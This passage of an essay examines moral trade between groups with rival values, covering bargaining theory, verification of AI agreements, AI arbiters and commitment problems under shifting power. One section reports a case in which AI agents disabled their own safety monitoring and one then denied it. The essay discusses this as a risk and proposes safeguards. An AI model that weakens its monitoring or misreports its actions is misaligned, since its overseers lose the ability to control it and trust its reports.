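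When many people make the same trade, an organiser can randomly leave some of them without a partner, as Coppock did with vote swappers, and compare the two groups to estimate how often the trade changes what people do. A site could use this estimate to work out how much the promises were worth overall and adjust the terms, without knowing which ones made no difference. Great powers can't do this, because there is no comparable country to leave out of the deal.

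Charities raise the same question when they claim that a certain sum will save a life. They have an incentive to quote a low figure, and someone else might have paid if the donor hadn't. Kaufman thinks independent evaluators can mostly handle this by tracking how effective each programme is and how much more money it can use. But he warns that a donation may fill a gap that other donors would have filled, which frees them to spend their money elsewhere. Rebecca and Christopher's $2,000 to Oxfam could have this effect. It matters little when a charity's supporters share the same values, but a compromise charity attracts people with very different values, so some of the money Rebecca frees up could go to a campaign for gun control.

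### Overstating how much you care

Each party to a negotiation has a reason to misrepresent its values. A group that exaggerates its reluctance to give up a forest may get more in return, and a group that wants to save the forest may concede less if it seems only mildly interested. If both misrepresent their values too much, they lose a deal that both wanted.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no set of bargaining rules can completely solve this problem. They consider a seller with a single object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range in which the other's value lies. The two ranges overlap, the two values are independent, either person can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the object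 is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

Getting both sides to state their values honestly can require a subsidy. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. Neither has a reason to lie if the price they pay or receive doesn't depend on what they say, so the buyer pays the value the seller states, 0.4, and the seller receives the value the buyer states, 0.7. Both now tell the truth and the sale goes ahead, but somebody has to provide the missing 0.3. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the missing amount averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can achieve every worthwhile sale with a smaller average subsidy.

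Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game studied by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson can achieve this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Both adjust their prices to get a better deal. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52. She sells to a buyer who values it at 0.7, since he offers 0.55, but not to one who values it at 0.6, since he offers only about 0.48, even though the object is worth 50% more to him than to her.

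Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, compare the average gains in this case with those from a fixed price of 1/2, which the buyer and seller can only accept or refuse:

| Procedure | Average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| A sale whenever the buyer's value is higher (needs a subsidy) | 1/6 | 100% |
| The best procedure without a subsidy | 9/64 | 27/32, or about 84% |
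| A fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The best procedure misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales but still captures 84 percent of the gains, because the sales it misses are those that would have produced the smallest gains. The fixed price does nearly as well and gives nobody a reason to lie.

Other distributions of values can be less favourable. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, but in some cases hardly more.

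### What carries over to moral trade

The theorem also applies to unselfish parties. A group that wants to save animals has as much reason to bluff as a merchant does, because any resources it keeps in one negotiation can help more animals elsewhere.

The problem depends on the two sides' ranges of possible values overlapping. In the Milky Way deal, everyone might know that distant galaxies are worth almost nothing to the majority and an enormous amount to the utilitarians. Any price between the two values would then work, and neither side could prevent the deal by slightly misstating its own. Even overlapping ranges are harmless in some cases. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, so a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile sale. Hidden values are therefore most harmful when the two sides' priorities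 may be close together, and such groups have less to gain from trading.

The theorem also assumes that people lie when lying benefits them. A deontologist who refuses to lie could state her true value and reach every worthwhile deal with someone equally honest. But each would have to know that the other was honest, and a liar would have reason to claim the same principles.

Other features of moral trade make the problem worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that both parties can express what the object is worth to them as a sum of money, but someone with a sacred value denies that any such sum exists. A negotiator could also falsely claim to hold a sacred value, and if such claims regularly won concessions, we should expect more of them. Moral goods also have few market prices, which makes it harder to choose a good fixed price. Whoever chooses it has to know roughly what each side is likely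 to care about, and nobody has much experience of what people will give up for resources such as a galaxy.

The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, but missing them is more worrying when the alternative is war than when the dispute is over a forest. If each side only slightly prefers peace to fighting, both sides see little gain in a deal, so bluffing could easily prevent it. Many of the people who suffered as a result would have had no part in the negotiations.

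### AI as a go-between

A mediator who hears both sides in confidence can spot a deal that neither would dare to propose. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives this job to a language model. The model talks briefly with each of two people, works out what they want, and proposes a binding deal that takes effect only if both accept it. In earlier work, a system called the Habermas Machine collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements that those people preferred to a human mediator's.

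Such a mediator can help people who negotiate badly, but the theorem still limits what it can achieve. In their proof, Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a coordinator to whom the buyer and seller each report their values in confidence, and show that this arrangement can reproduce the result of any other way of bargaining. A confidential AI is a coordinator of this kind. In the uniform case, it could help people get 84 percent of the possible gains. To get them more, it would need a subsidy or evidence of their values beyond what they chose to tell it, which their past votes and spending might provide.

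AI and secure hardware can do more to protect secrets that come up in a negotiation. An inventor usually has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who already knows the idea no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with John Harrison, the clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea and then waited some forty years for his full reward. The paper proposes that each party send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that outsiders can't read. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the session. The buyer caps what his agent can spend and the seller's agent can reject a low offer, which limits the damage when an agent makes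 a mistake.

Political leaders might find this even more useful than inventors would, because people can take offence at the mere question of what a holy place is worth. Two AI delegates could discuss that question inside the hardware and leave no record if they failed to agree. But believers who learned that such talks had taken place might be just as angry.

The hardware is already practical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites tests in which the protection slowed language models on recent NVIDIA chips by at most 7 percent. It also describes remote attestation, which lets users confirm which model is running before they give it information. But researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring how long its operations take or tracking how it uses memory.

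A language model that negotiates inside the hardware also has to judge how much to reveal. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the instructions to the seller's agent describe the environment as tamper-proof. A dishonest buyer could write the same description of an ordinary computer, so the agent needs some way to check the attestation for itself.

According to Stephenson and colleagues, the hardware can therefore protect a secret only if the expected gain from stealing it is no greater than the expected penalty. Suppose a single company runs the hardware and has a 90 percent chance of being caught if it steals a secret. If caught, it gains nothing and loses $10 million. Secrets worth up to $90 million are then safe with it. Splitting a secret among several companies can raise this limit, but it is hard to imagine a penalty large enough to protect a secret that could decide a war.

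### Inspecting without learning secrets

States resist inspection partly because an inspector looking for violations will see other things too. An ideal inspector would examine everything but report only one fact that both sides had agreed on in advance, such as whether a data centre had trained a forbidden model. A human inspector would remember the rest, but an AI inspector could run inside sealed hardware that output a one-word answer and then erased its memory.

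Cryptographers have a stricter version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) asks whether people could check an AI's work this way, ideally with much less effort than the work took. Saving effort like this has known limits when the work relies on outside sources of information, even if nothing needs to stay private.

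Several groups have studied how states could verify an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking that large-scale AI development and use follow agreed rules, and arranges them in six layers. Each layer contains one mechanism for every part of the task, so states that distrusted one layer could rely on another. Much of the technology still needs research.

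*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one design. Devices on every cable in and out of a data centre compute a short code, called a hash, from all the data that passes. The hash would change if anyone altered the data, so it commits the owner to that data without revealing it. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them, which goes to a secure facility to be checked against the rules. Another device removes hidden channels, such as messages in the timing of signals. Since neither side would trust a chip that the other might have tampered with, the design copies the signals with simple optical splitters, and the two sides generate any random numbers together. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

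That is cheap for an arms control treaty, but the system can only check cables that the inspectors know about. A state could do its forbidden work in an undeclared data centre, so the other side would still need satellites, spies or records of chip sales to look for one.

Unlike most arms treaties, moral trades can also depend on questions that inspectors can't settle. Inspectors can establish which programs ran in a data centre, but not whether any of them suffered if the two sides disagree about which programs can suffer. The parties would have to define the promise in observable terms, such as a list of banned programs, and a group that cared little about the promise could comply with the list while defeating its purpose.

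### Can the parties trust an AI checker?

Some deals can't be fully spelled out as a list, so someone has to judge whether a group has kept to the spirit of the deal. Forethought describes how AI could serve as an arbiter, mainly for bets on the results of moral inquiry. The two parties choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree in advance on the wording of the question, the date, and the tests of fairness and rigour that the model has to pass. The model can then decide for either party or cancel the deal. It has no personal ties to them, and its biases may be easier to examine than a human judge's. But the parties have to bargain over the model and the wording, and each will prefer the choices that favour its own side.

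A modest form of AI arbitration already exists. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international branch (AAA-ICDR, 2025) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that both parties must opt in, and that the AI only drafts the award and a human is still involved. These disputes fall under a legal system that both parties accept, and neither party is likely to have military force.

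An arbiter also has to be hard to manipulate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far a model's legal decisions depend on the advocate's skill and the order of the arguments. A judge has to be open to persuasion to give a fair hearing, but if skilful advocacy can win a weak case, the group with the better AI delegate will win more of its disputes.

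Bias is a further concern when the parties come from different cultures. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) is optimistic about AI mediation, but its participants were based in the United States. It cautions that language models may take an overly Western view, which could worsen disputes between cultures. Groups with rival moral views would be right to ask whose texts the model judging them was trained on.

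Some recent evidence concerns whether AI systems respect oversight at all. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which an AI agent working on a routine task weakened the safety monitoring around it after treating ordinary instructions as permission. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

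We can't tell from two cases how often this happens. Neither agent was acting as an inspector or a judge, and OpenAI found out what they had done. But a treaty inspector would have to leave safeguards alone and report truthfully on its own conduct, which these agents failed to do. Remote attestation wouldn't have helped, since it can prove that the agreed model is running but not that the model is honest. The agents apparently didn't need a motive to favour anyone, and an inspector that falsely reported compliance in order to finish its task would do as much damage as one that a rival had bribed.

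The parties could reduce this risk by comparing reports from several models made by different developers, though models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. They could also test the inspector by planting violations that it can't distinguish from real ones. If they keep the raw records, someone could check a disputed finding later.

OpenAI tells developers that its system for monitoring AI agents can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. Rival powers using AI to monitor an agreement would have to guard against both errors, because a missed violation could give one side a dangerous lead and a false alarm could provoke retaliation against a side that had kept its word. If an AI reported a violation, they could send human inspectors from both sides and wait for their findings before doing anything hard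 to undo.

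## What holds the parties to a deal when power shifts?

Even perfect inspection can't stop a party that has become strong enough to break the deal openly. If Paul goes back to eating meat, Victoria can stop donating, and their deal needs no other enforcement. But a group that has just conquered its neighbour doesn't have to worry about how the neighbour will respond.

### Rawls's objection

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sensible negotiators choose terms that neither side would gain by breaking, so both keep them, partly to protect their reputation for honouring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

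Rawls's example is the religious conflict of sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If neither could defeat the other, they might accept toleration for a time, but whichever faith became dominant would abandon it. Rawls therefore asks whether each group would keep supporting an agreement after becoming much more powerful. In an overlapping consensus, each group would, because it values the agreed principles for their own sake.

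French history comes close to a test of this. In 1598 Henri IV's Edict of Nantes gave the Protestant Huguenots limited freedom of worship, and they kept garrisons in some towns. According to Dees's *Establishing Toleration*, Catholics and Huguenots never came to trust each other, though both more or less trusted Henri's government. By 1629 the crown had taken the Huguenots' strongholds, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. This broadly fits Rawls's prediction, although the Huguenots kept a shrinking legal right to worship for more than 50 years after they lost the means to defend it.

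A moral trade is not necessarily safer than a treaty between selfish states, even though each party has moral reasons for it, because a group's morality may favour breaking the deal once the group can have everything. The Catholics and Protestants had moral reasons for persecuting each other. If the utilitarians in the Milky Way deal became strong enough to take the Milky Way too, their view would favour taking it whenever the gain in wellbeing exceeded the harm. Rawls has a similar worry about utilitarians, since suppressing some people's liberties might maximise total welfare. A moral trade passes his test only if the parties' moral views also give them a reason to keep agreements when they no longer need to, as the views of Ord's honest deontologists do.

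### In defence of the modus vivendi

Several philosophers think Rawls dismissed the modus vivendi too quickly. John Gray argues that people with incompatible ideals can live together without common values if they have institutions they can all accept. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2018) finds that Gray's approach deals with diversity better than more orthodox defences of liberalism, but gives up liberalism's claim to be morally superior to other kinds of regime. Rival powers might see that as an advantage, since they could make peace without first agreeing to be liberal.

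John Horton thinks Rawls defined modus vivendi too narrowly. In his view, people build one from whatever they have available, including moral beliefs and customs as well as self-interest. They may come to regard the result as legitimate even if none of them considers it fully just, which gives them a reason to keep it when power shifts. Fabian Wendt explained to 3:AM why he thinks peace is at least as important as justice. Someone who agreed would have a moral reason to leave an imperfect settlement alone, even after becoming strong enough to improve it by force.

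These defences add other motives to self-interest. Basu (2021) observes in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that they don't show self-interest alone would be enough, but argues that in a democracy it can be. A losing party accepts an election result because it expects to win some later ones. A losing government steps down because too many people would resist if it didn't. Nobody can overthrow a democracy alone, so each citizen's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. She even has a reason to defend rights that benefit only other people, because she expects them to defend hers.

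This argument works because a democracy creates a government that can enforce its rules. Basu rejects Rawls's comparison with a treaty because a treaty leaves states with no authority above them. Rawls's objection therefore still applies to deals between rival powers. But such powers might be able to copy one feature of Basu's democracy by sharing a settlement among, say, ten blocs, so that if one breaks it, the others can defend the victim. This protection fails if there are only two blocs, since nobody is left to help, or if one bloc can defeat all the others together.

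### How a truce can become a principle

Rawls thinks a modus vivendi can grow into something better. In his account, people first accept toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. Most have never worked out exactly how their religion or philosophy bears on politics, so they are free to value the new arrangement for the good it does. If they later notice that it conflicts with their wider beliefs, they may adjust the beliefs. Trust grows as each group sees the others do their part year after year. Rawls suggests that people find it hard to believe in the damnation of those they have long cooperated with on fair terms.

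Forethought gives an example of beliefs changing to match behaviour. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. But because the government was far stronger than the church, the case is better evidence that a weak group can come to believe in a rule imposed on it than that two equals can come to believe in a truce.

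Rawls's process takes generations, and until it is complete, peace has to rest on self-interest. If advanced AI shifts the balance of power within a few years, the process may not have time to finish. AI could also remove some of the vagueness that Rawls relies on. If a group asked its AI delegate to work out everything the group's values implied, the group might discover every conflict between those values and the settlement before it had grown attached to the settlement.

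Rawls also thinks that people must settle their basic rights permanently. As long as those rights are open to bargaining, each side may prolong old quarrels in the hope of renegotiating from a stronger position. A permanent settlement is difficult for groups that are still working out what they value.

### The value of future cooperation

Game theory gives a more exact version of Rawls's problem. Groups A and B disagree about two issues, and each gives its main issue 9 points and the other 1 point. Suppose they face both issues every year. While they keep their deal, each gets 9 points a year. If A breaks the deal and seizes both issues, it gets 10 points that year. B then refuses to deal with A again, and they go back to fighting over everything, which is worth 5 points a year to each.

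Whether A gains from cheating depends on its discount factor, *d*, which is how much a point next year is worth to it compared with a point now. The discount factor is lower if A is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. Keeping the deal forever is worth 9 + 9*d* + 9*d*² and so on, which adds up to 9/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 10 points now and 5 points in every later year. A therefore does at least as well by keeping the deal if

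9/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 9 ≥ 10 − 5*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.2. This condition is easy to meet because A only has to value next year's points a fifth as much as this year's. The deal can still hold if B would take *n* years to notice the cheating, but the condition becomes *d*ⁿ ≥ 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal holds as long as B would notice within 15 years.

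This calculation assumes that B can still retaliate. If a single breach allowed A to decide both issues forever, cheating would be worth 10/(1 − *d*), which is more than the 9/(1 − *d*) from keeping the deal for every discount factor below 1. No amount of patience would then make A keep the deal. A more patient group has more to gain from the breach, because it cares more about the extra point it would get in every future year.

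There are also cases in between, where a breach might bring permanent dominance but might fail. Let *q* be the chance that it succeeds, and suppose that after a failed breach the groups go back to 5 points a year each. A then keeps the deal if *d*(1 − *q*) is at least 0.2. Even an extremely patient A would cheat if its chance of success were more than 80 percent. The deal is much more fragile if the groups' priorities are closer together:

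| Points each group gives its main issue | Yearly value of keeping the deal | Lowest discount factor at which the deal holds, if B can always retaliate | Highest chance of permanent dominance that an extremely patient group would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | The deal never holds | None |

These figures also assume that the winner loses nothing by taking over. If the fighting permanently destroyed a fifth of what was at stake, A would get only 8 points a year from ruling alone, so it would keep a deal worth 9 even if it were certain to win. It would still break a deal worth 7. Differences in values therefore help to keep the peace by making conquest less attractive. In the Milky Way deal, the majority already gets 99 points out of 100, so almost any loss from conquest would deter it. But a decisive lead in AI might allow a group to take over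 without much of a fight, and then a single extra point could be enough to tempt it.

### Promises a rising power can't make

A deal can also fail because the side losing power expects the other to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that they sometimes can't commit to a settlement. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to keep treating its rival fairly, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. The rival may therefore attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

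Suppose powers A and B share 100 units of income a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the winner the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning now, so each could expect 40 units a year from a war. Next year a new technology will permanently raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent. B could then expect only 8 units a year from a war, so A will not need to leave B more than that.

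With a discount factor of 0.9, a war now is worth 400 units to B. If B waits, the most it can expect from A is all 100 units this year and 8 a year afterwards, which is worth only 172. B therefore attacks. An equal split forever would be worth 500 units to each side, and A would gladly promise one, but B has no reason to believe the promise.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of failure. When the shift is small, the rising side can compensate the declining side in advance. In the example, A could buy peace if its chance of winning were going to rise to 58 percent, but not if it were going to rise much further. Powell thinks commitment problems also cause wars over things nobody can divide. Two groups that both want a holy city could draw lots for it instead of fighting, but neither could trust the other to hand it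 over after losing the draw.

Moral trade means that a rising power gives up less by showing restraint. In the two-issue example, A gains only 1 point by taking the issue that B values at 9. A might give up that point to keep its reputation with other groups, or to avoid a small risk of war. But B would be relying on A's willingness to make a small sacrifice to protect almost everything B cares about.

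The same problem arises within countries. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a rich elite that faces a possible revolution and offers to share its wealth with the poor. The poor expect the elite to withdraw the offer once the danger passes, so they may revolt anyway. The elite can make its offer credible by giving the poor the vote, which is hard to take back. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib use this argument to defend democracy as a way of governing the far future. They accept that new technology might make revolution impossible and so remove the elite's reason to share. But they think it could also give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, or bring rulers into conflict with the AI agents that serve them.

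The elite solved this by handing over some of its power while it still had a reason to. A rising state could similarly give its rival control of a factory that the rising state's weapons depend on. It would have to do so before the balance of power shifted, and the rival would need to be sure that the state couldn't secretly build another factory.

### Peace in India's medieval ports

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) offers historical evidence on when trade restrains violence. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created the world's largest textile market, and Muslims had much better access to it than anyone else. Jha identified 59 towns that had been overseas trading ports in this period and compared their record of Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 with that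 of other South Asian towns. Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade more than a century before 1850.

About 10 percent of the medieval ports had at least one riot during those hundred years, compared with about 40 percent of the other towns. The ports also had about a fifth as many riots on average, although they were poorer and more religiously mixed, traits usually associated with more violence. After Jha allowed for geography and political history, a medieval port was still about 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot. Between 1950 and 1995 the difference was smaller, but the ports were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns.

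Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline to test whether Muslim traders had simply chosen towns where people were already tolerant. Monsoon storms made sheltered inlets valuable to medieval ships, and there is no obvious reason why people near an inlet should have been more tolerant to begin with. Towns that became ports because of their natural harbours showed a similar reduction in violence. Silt has since closed some of the old ports to shipping, and these have stayed just as peaceful, so continuing trade can't be the explanation. Modern overseas ports show no such effect.

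This evidence is strong for a historical study, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Only 17 percent of the natural-harbour towns that never became medieval ports had a riot, so part of the raw difference between ports and other towns may come from being on the coast.

Jha attributes the peace to the Muslim traders' network of trading contacts, which stretched to Mecca. Hindus couldn't seize the network and it was too large for them to copy, so they would lose the trade if they drove the traders out. Land, machines and ordinary craft skills don't protect their owners like this, because an attacker can take or learn them. Overland trade didn't leave the same legacy of peace either, because Hindu merchants could divide a land route into short stages and run it themselves.

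The gains also had to reach the local population. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade fairly easily, so traders competed and local people got better prices. When a small minority keeps the profits of trade to itself, as other merchant communities have, its wealth can make it a target. Jha adds in *Trading for peace* that a vulnerable group needs some way to make its attackers worse off. A mobile group can threaten to leave, and a settled one can withhold its work if others find that work hard to monitor.

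Over time, people in the ports developed institutions that helped keep the peace, such as joint businesses and merchant organisations with both Hindu and Muslim members. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a major centre in the old port of Surat, paid for clinics that also served non-Muslims. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar proportion of Muslims, but it grew up around a royal court where Hindu and Muslim artisans competed for the same patrons. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in 24 days of violence in Ahmadabad, while Surat gained a reputation as an "oasis of peace".

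These findings suggest a way around the problem of permanent dominance, since a conqueror who can't seize what its partner contributes may gain less from ruling alone than from keeping the deal. They also give Rawls some support, because peace in the ports lasted long after its original economic basis had gone. But Jha attributes this to local institutions and habits, which may have survived without anyone adopting a new principle of toleration.

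But this was ordinary trade in cloth and shipping, which Hindus and Muslims could have carried on just as well if they had shared a religion but differed in their access to markets. The study therefore shows that valuable exchange can restrain violence between groups with different beliefs, but not that exchange based on those differences would do the same.

Many moral trades would also fail Jha's main condition. In the Milky Way deal, each group leaves the other some territory, which a conqueror could take. If one group pays another to treat digital minds well, the paying group could stop paying and impose its own rules once it became stronger. Rival groups would be safer if each also depended on the other for something it could neither seize nor copy. That may become harder to arrange if advanced AI can learn almost any skill.

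### Ways to bind a great power

Forethought considers how the United States and China might enforce an agreement to share future resources. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter a country that could become dominant by breaking the agreement. Forethought first suggests keeping either country from reaching that position. The two would grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or tried to take more than its share. Instead of one enormous temptation to break the agreement, each country would face many small ones, which a patient country can resist.

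For this to work, each side has to see what the other is building, and no single breach can be decisive. Whether a breach would be decisive depends partly on whether the available technology favours attack or defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states' ability to sabotage each other's AI projects deters them from seeking dominance.

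The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This fits Rawls's view that a deal resting on a balance of power may not survive a shift in that balance, although the American government said it withdrew because it was worried about missiles from other countries.

Balanced growth is also harder to maintain when growth is fast. Suppose each side's capabilities double every year. If one side secretly doubled its own every six months instead, it would be four times as strong as the other after two years. The risk of a secret build-up is one reason Forethought thinks a balance based on mutual deterrence may be too fragile.

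The two countries could instead start with a deal that covers only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and commit to negotiating again towards the end of that period. Forethought compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

If a deal has an end date, whoever is stronger when it expires will get better terms in the next one. Both sides may therefore race to build up their strength beforehand, and the race could destroy the original deal. This is Rawls's worry about leaving basic questions open. A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a side that cheats in the final year has no more cooperation under that deal to lose. The parties could reduce both problems by letting different parts of the agreement expire at different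 times, so that each side always has something to lose by cheating.

Forethought's third suggestion is that each side use AI to bind itself to the deal. A country could authorize AI systems to retaliate against a breach even if its leaders no longer saw any point in it. The Soviet Union built a crude version of this, called Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. An AI system could respond to a small breach with a small punishment. A country could also install a system that would damage the country's own assets if the country broke the deal.

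In the two-issue example, such a system would deter A from a breach that brought permanent dominance if it penalized A by more than 1 point a year. If the groups gave their main issues only 7 points, the penalty would have to exceed 3 points a year. Groups with very different priorities could therefore use milder penalties, which would do less harm if the system made a mistake.

A must be unable to escape the penalty. Once dominant, A could switch the system off unless the damage came too quickly or the controls were out of its reach. B would also have to be sure that A hadn't built in a secret override, which brings back the problem of inspection. Since AI systems don't always follow their instructions, both sides would have to accept some risk that a false alarm would trigger a punishment nobody could stop.

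The United States and China could also jointly build an AI-controlled military force to enforce the deal, but each would have to be sure that the other couldn't capture it.

A more familiar approach is for the two sides to merge some of their functions, so that each depends on the other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make another war less likely. This is close to Jha's condition, because a country that attacks its partner loses something it can't easily replace. But the merging took decades, and Britain was later able to leave.

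Forethought is unsure whether an agreement on this scale is possible, though more hopeful than not. Its suggestions can support one another. For example, balanced growth could keep either side from becoming dominant while both sides tested systems for binding themselves to the agreement. Leaders may still refuse to trust their country's survival to something so unfamiliar.

### How far the United States and China have got

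By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held talks on AI and endorsed some general principles. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That year each country also backed the other's resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. The American resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one for helping developing countries to build and use it. Both covered only non-military uses, and neither is legally binding.

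In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, but set no rules for this.

These statements commit the two countries to much less than the agreement Forethought describes. They contain no limit on how fast either country may develop AI, no right of inspection and no division of future resources.

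## How does unequal power change the terms?

Two groups that can gain from a deal usually have many deals to choose from, and some are much better for one group than for the other. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting which deal they will choose. The rule also shows how the terms change as one side becomes stronger.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. If one deal gives them gains of 4 and 4 and another gives them 7 and 1, they choose the first, because 16 is more than 7. A deal that gives either party no gain has a product of zero.

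Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions get identical results. Removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. And the result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures value, which suits moral trade because the groups' scores aren't on a common scale. If we double all of one group's scores, every product doubles, so the same deal still has the highest product.

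Groups A and B from the earlier example disagree about two issues. A gives the first issue 9 points and the second 1 point, while B does the reverse. If they make no deal, they compete for control of both issues, and A wins with probability *p*. We assume for now that the contest destroys nothing, so A expects 10*p* points from it and B expects 10(1 − *p*).

In the simplest deal, each group decides the issue it cares about more and gets 9 points. If A is stronger, it can demand a share *s* of the second issue as well, which raises its own score to 9 + *s* and lowers B's to 9 − 9*s*. Subtracting the fallbacks gives the product of the two gains:

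(9 + *s* − 10*p*) × (10*p* − 1 − 9*s*)

As *s* grows, this product changes at a rate of 100*p* − 82 − 18*s*. If *p* is 0.82 or less, the rate is never positive, so A gets none of the second issue under Nash's rule and both groups still get 9 points. If *p* is higher, the product is largest when *s* is (100*p* − 82)/18, which leaves B with 50(1 − *p*) points.

The table compares these results with those of a rival rule, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975.

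| A's chance of winning | Fallback (A, B) | Nash (A, B) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5, 5 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| 70% | 7, 3 | 9, 9 | 9.1, 7.9 |
| 82% | 8.2, 1.8 | 9, 9 | 9.3, 6.6 |
| 90% | 9, 1 | 9.4, 5 | 9.4, 5 |
| 95% | 9.5, 0.5 | 9.7, 2.5 | 9.7, 2.5 |
| 100% | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

Under Nash's rule, B keeps all 9 points even when its chance of winning is as low as 18 percent, because any further concession would take nine points from B for each point it gave A. Once A's chance of winning passes 82 percent, B loses half a point for each extra percentage point. At 90 percent, A expects 9 points from the contest and gains nothing from the simple deal, so B has to give up four-ninths of the second issue.

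The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. When A has a 70 percent chance of winning, A could gain at most about 2.7 points and B at most about 6.2. Each gets 79 percent of its maximum gain, which brings B's total to 7.9 points. Moderate inequality therefore lowers B's total under this rule but not under Nash's. The two rules give the same result when A's chance of winning is 90 percent or higher.

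Under both rules, differences in priorities protect the weaker side until the imbalance is extreme. This protection shrinks as the groups' priorities become more similar. If each group gave its main issue 7 points and the other 3, B's terms under Nash's rule would start to worsen once A's chance of winning passed 58 percent. At 80 percent, B would get only 3.3 points. If both groups gave each issue 5 points, B would get no more than its fallback.

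The losses that fighting would cause protect the weaker side too. If a contest would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Nash's rule gives B its full 9 points even when A is certain to win, because A would get only 8 by fighting. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives B about 6. B is in danger when A can win easily and without destroying much.

Neither rule makes these terms fair. B's share shrinks only because A has become more likely to win, which is no evidence that A has the better moral view.

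### How power could become that unequal

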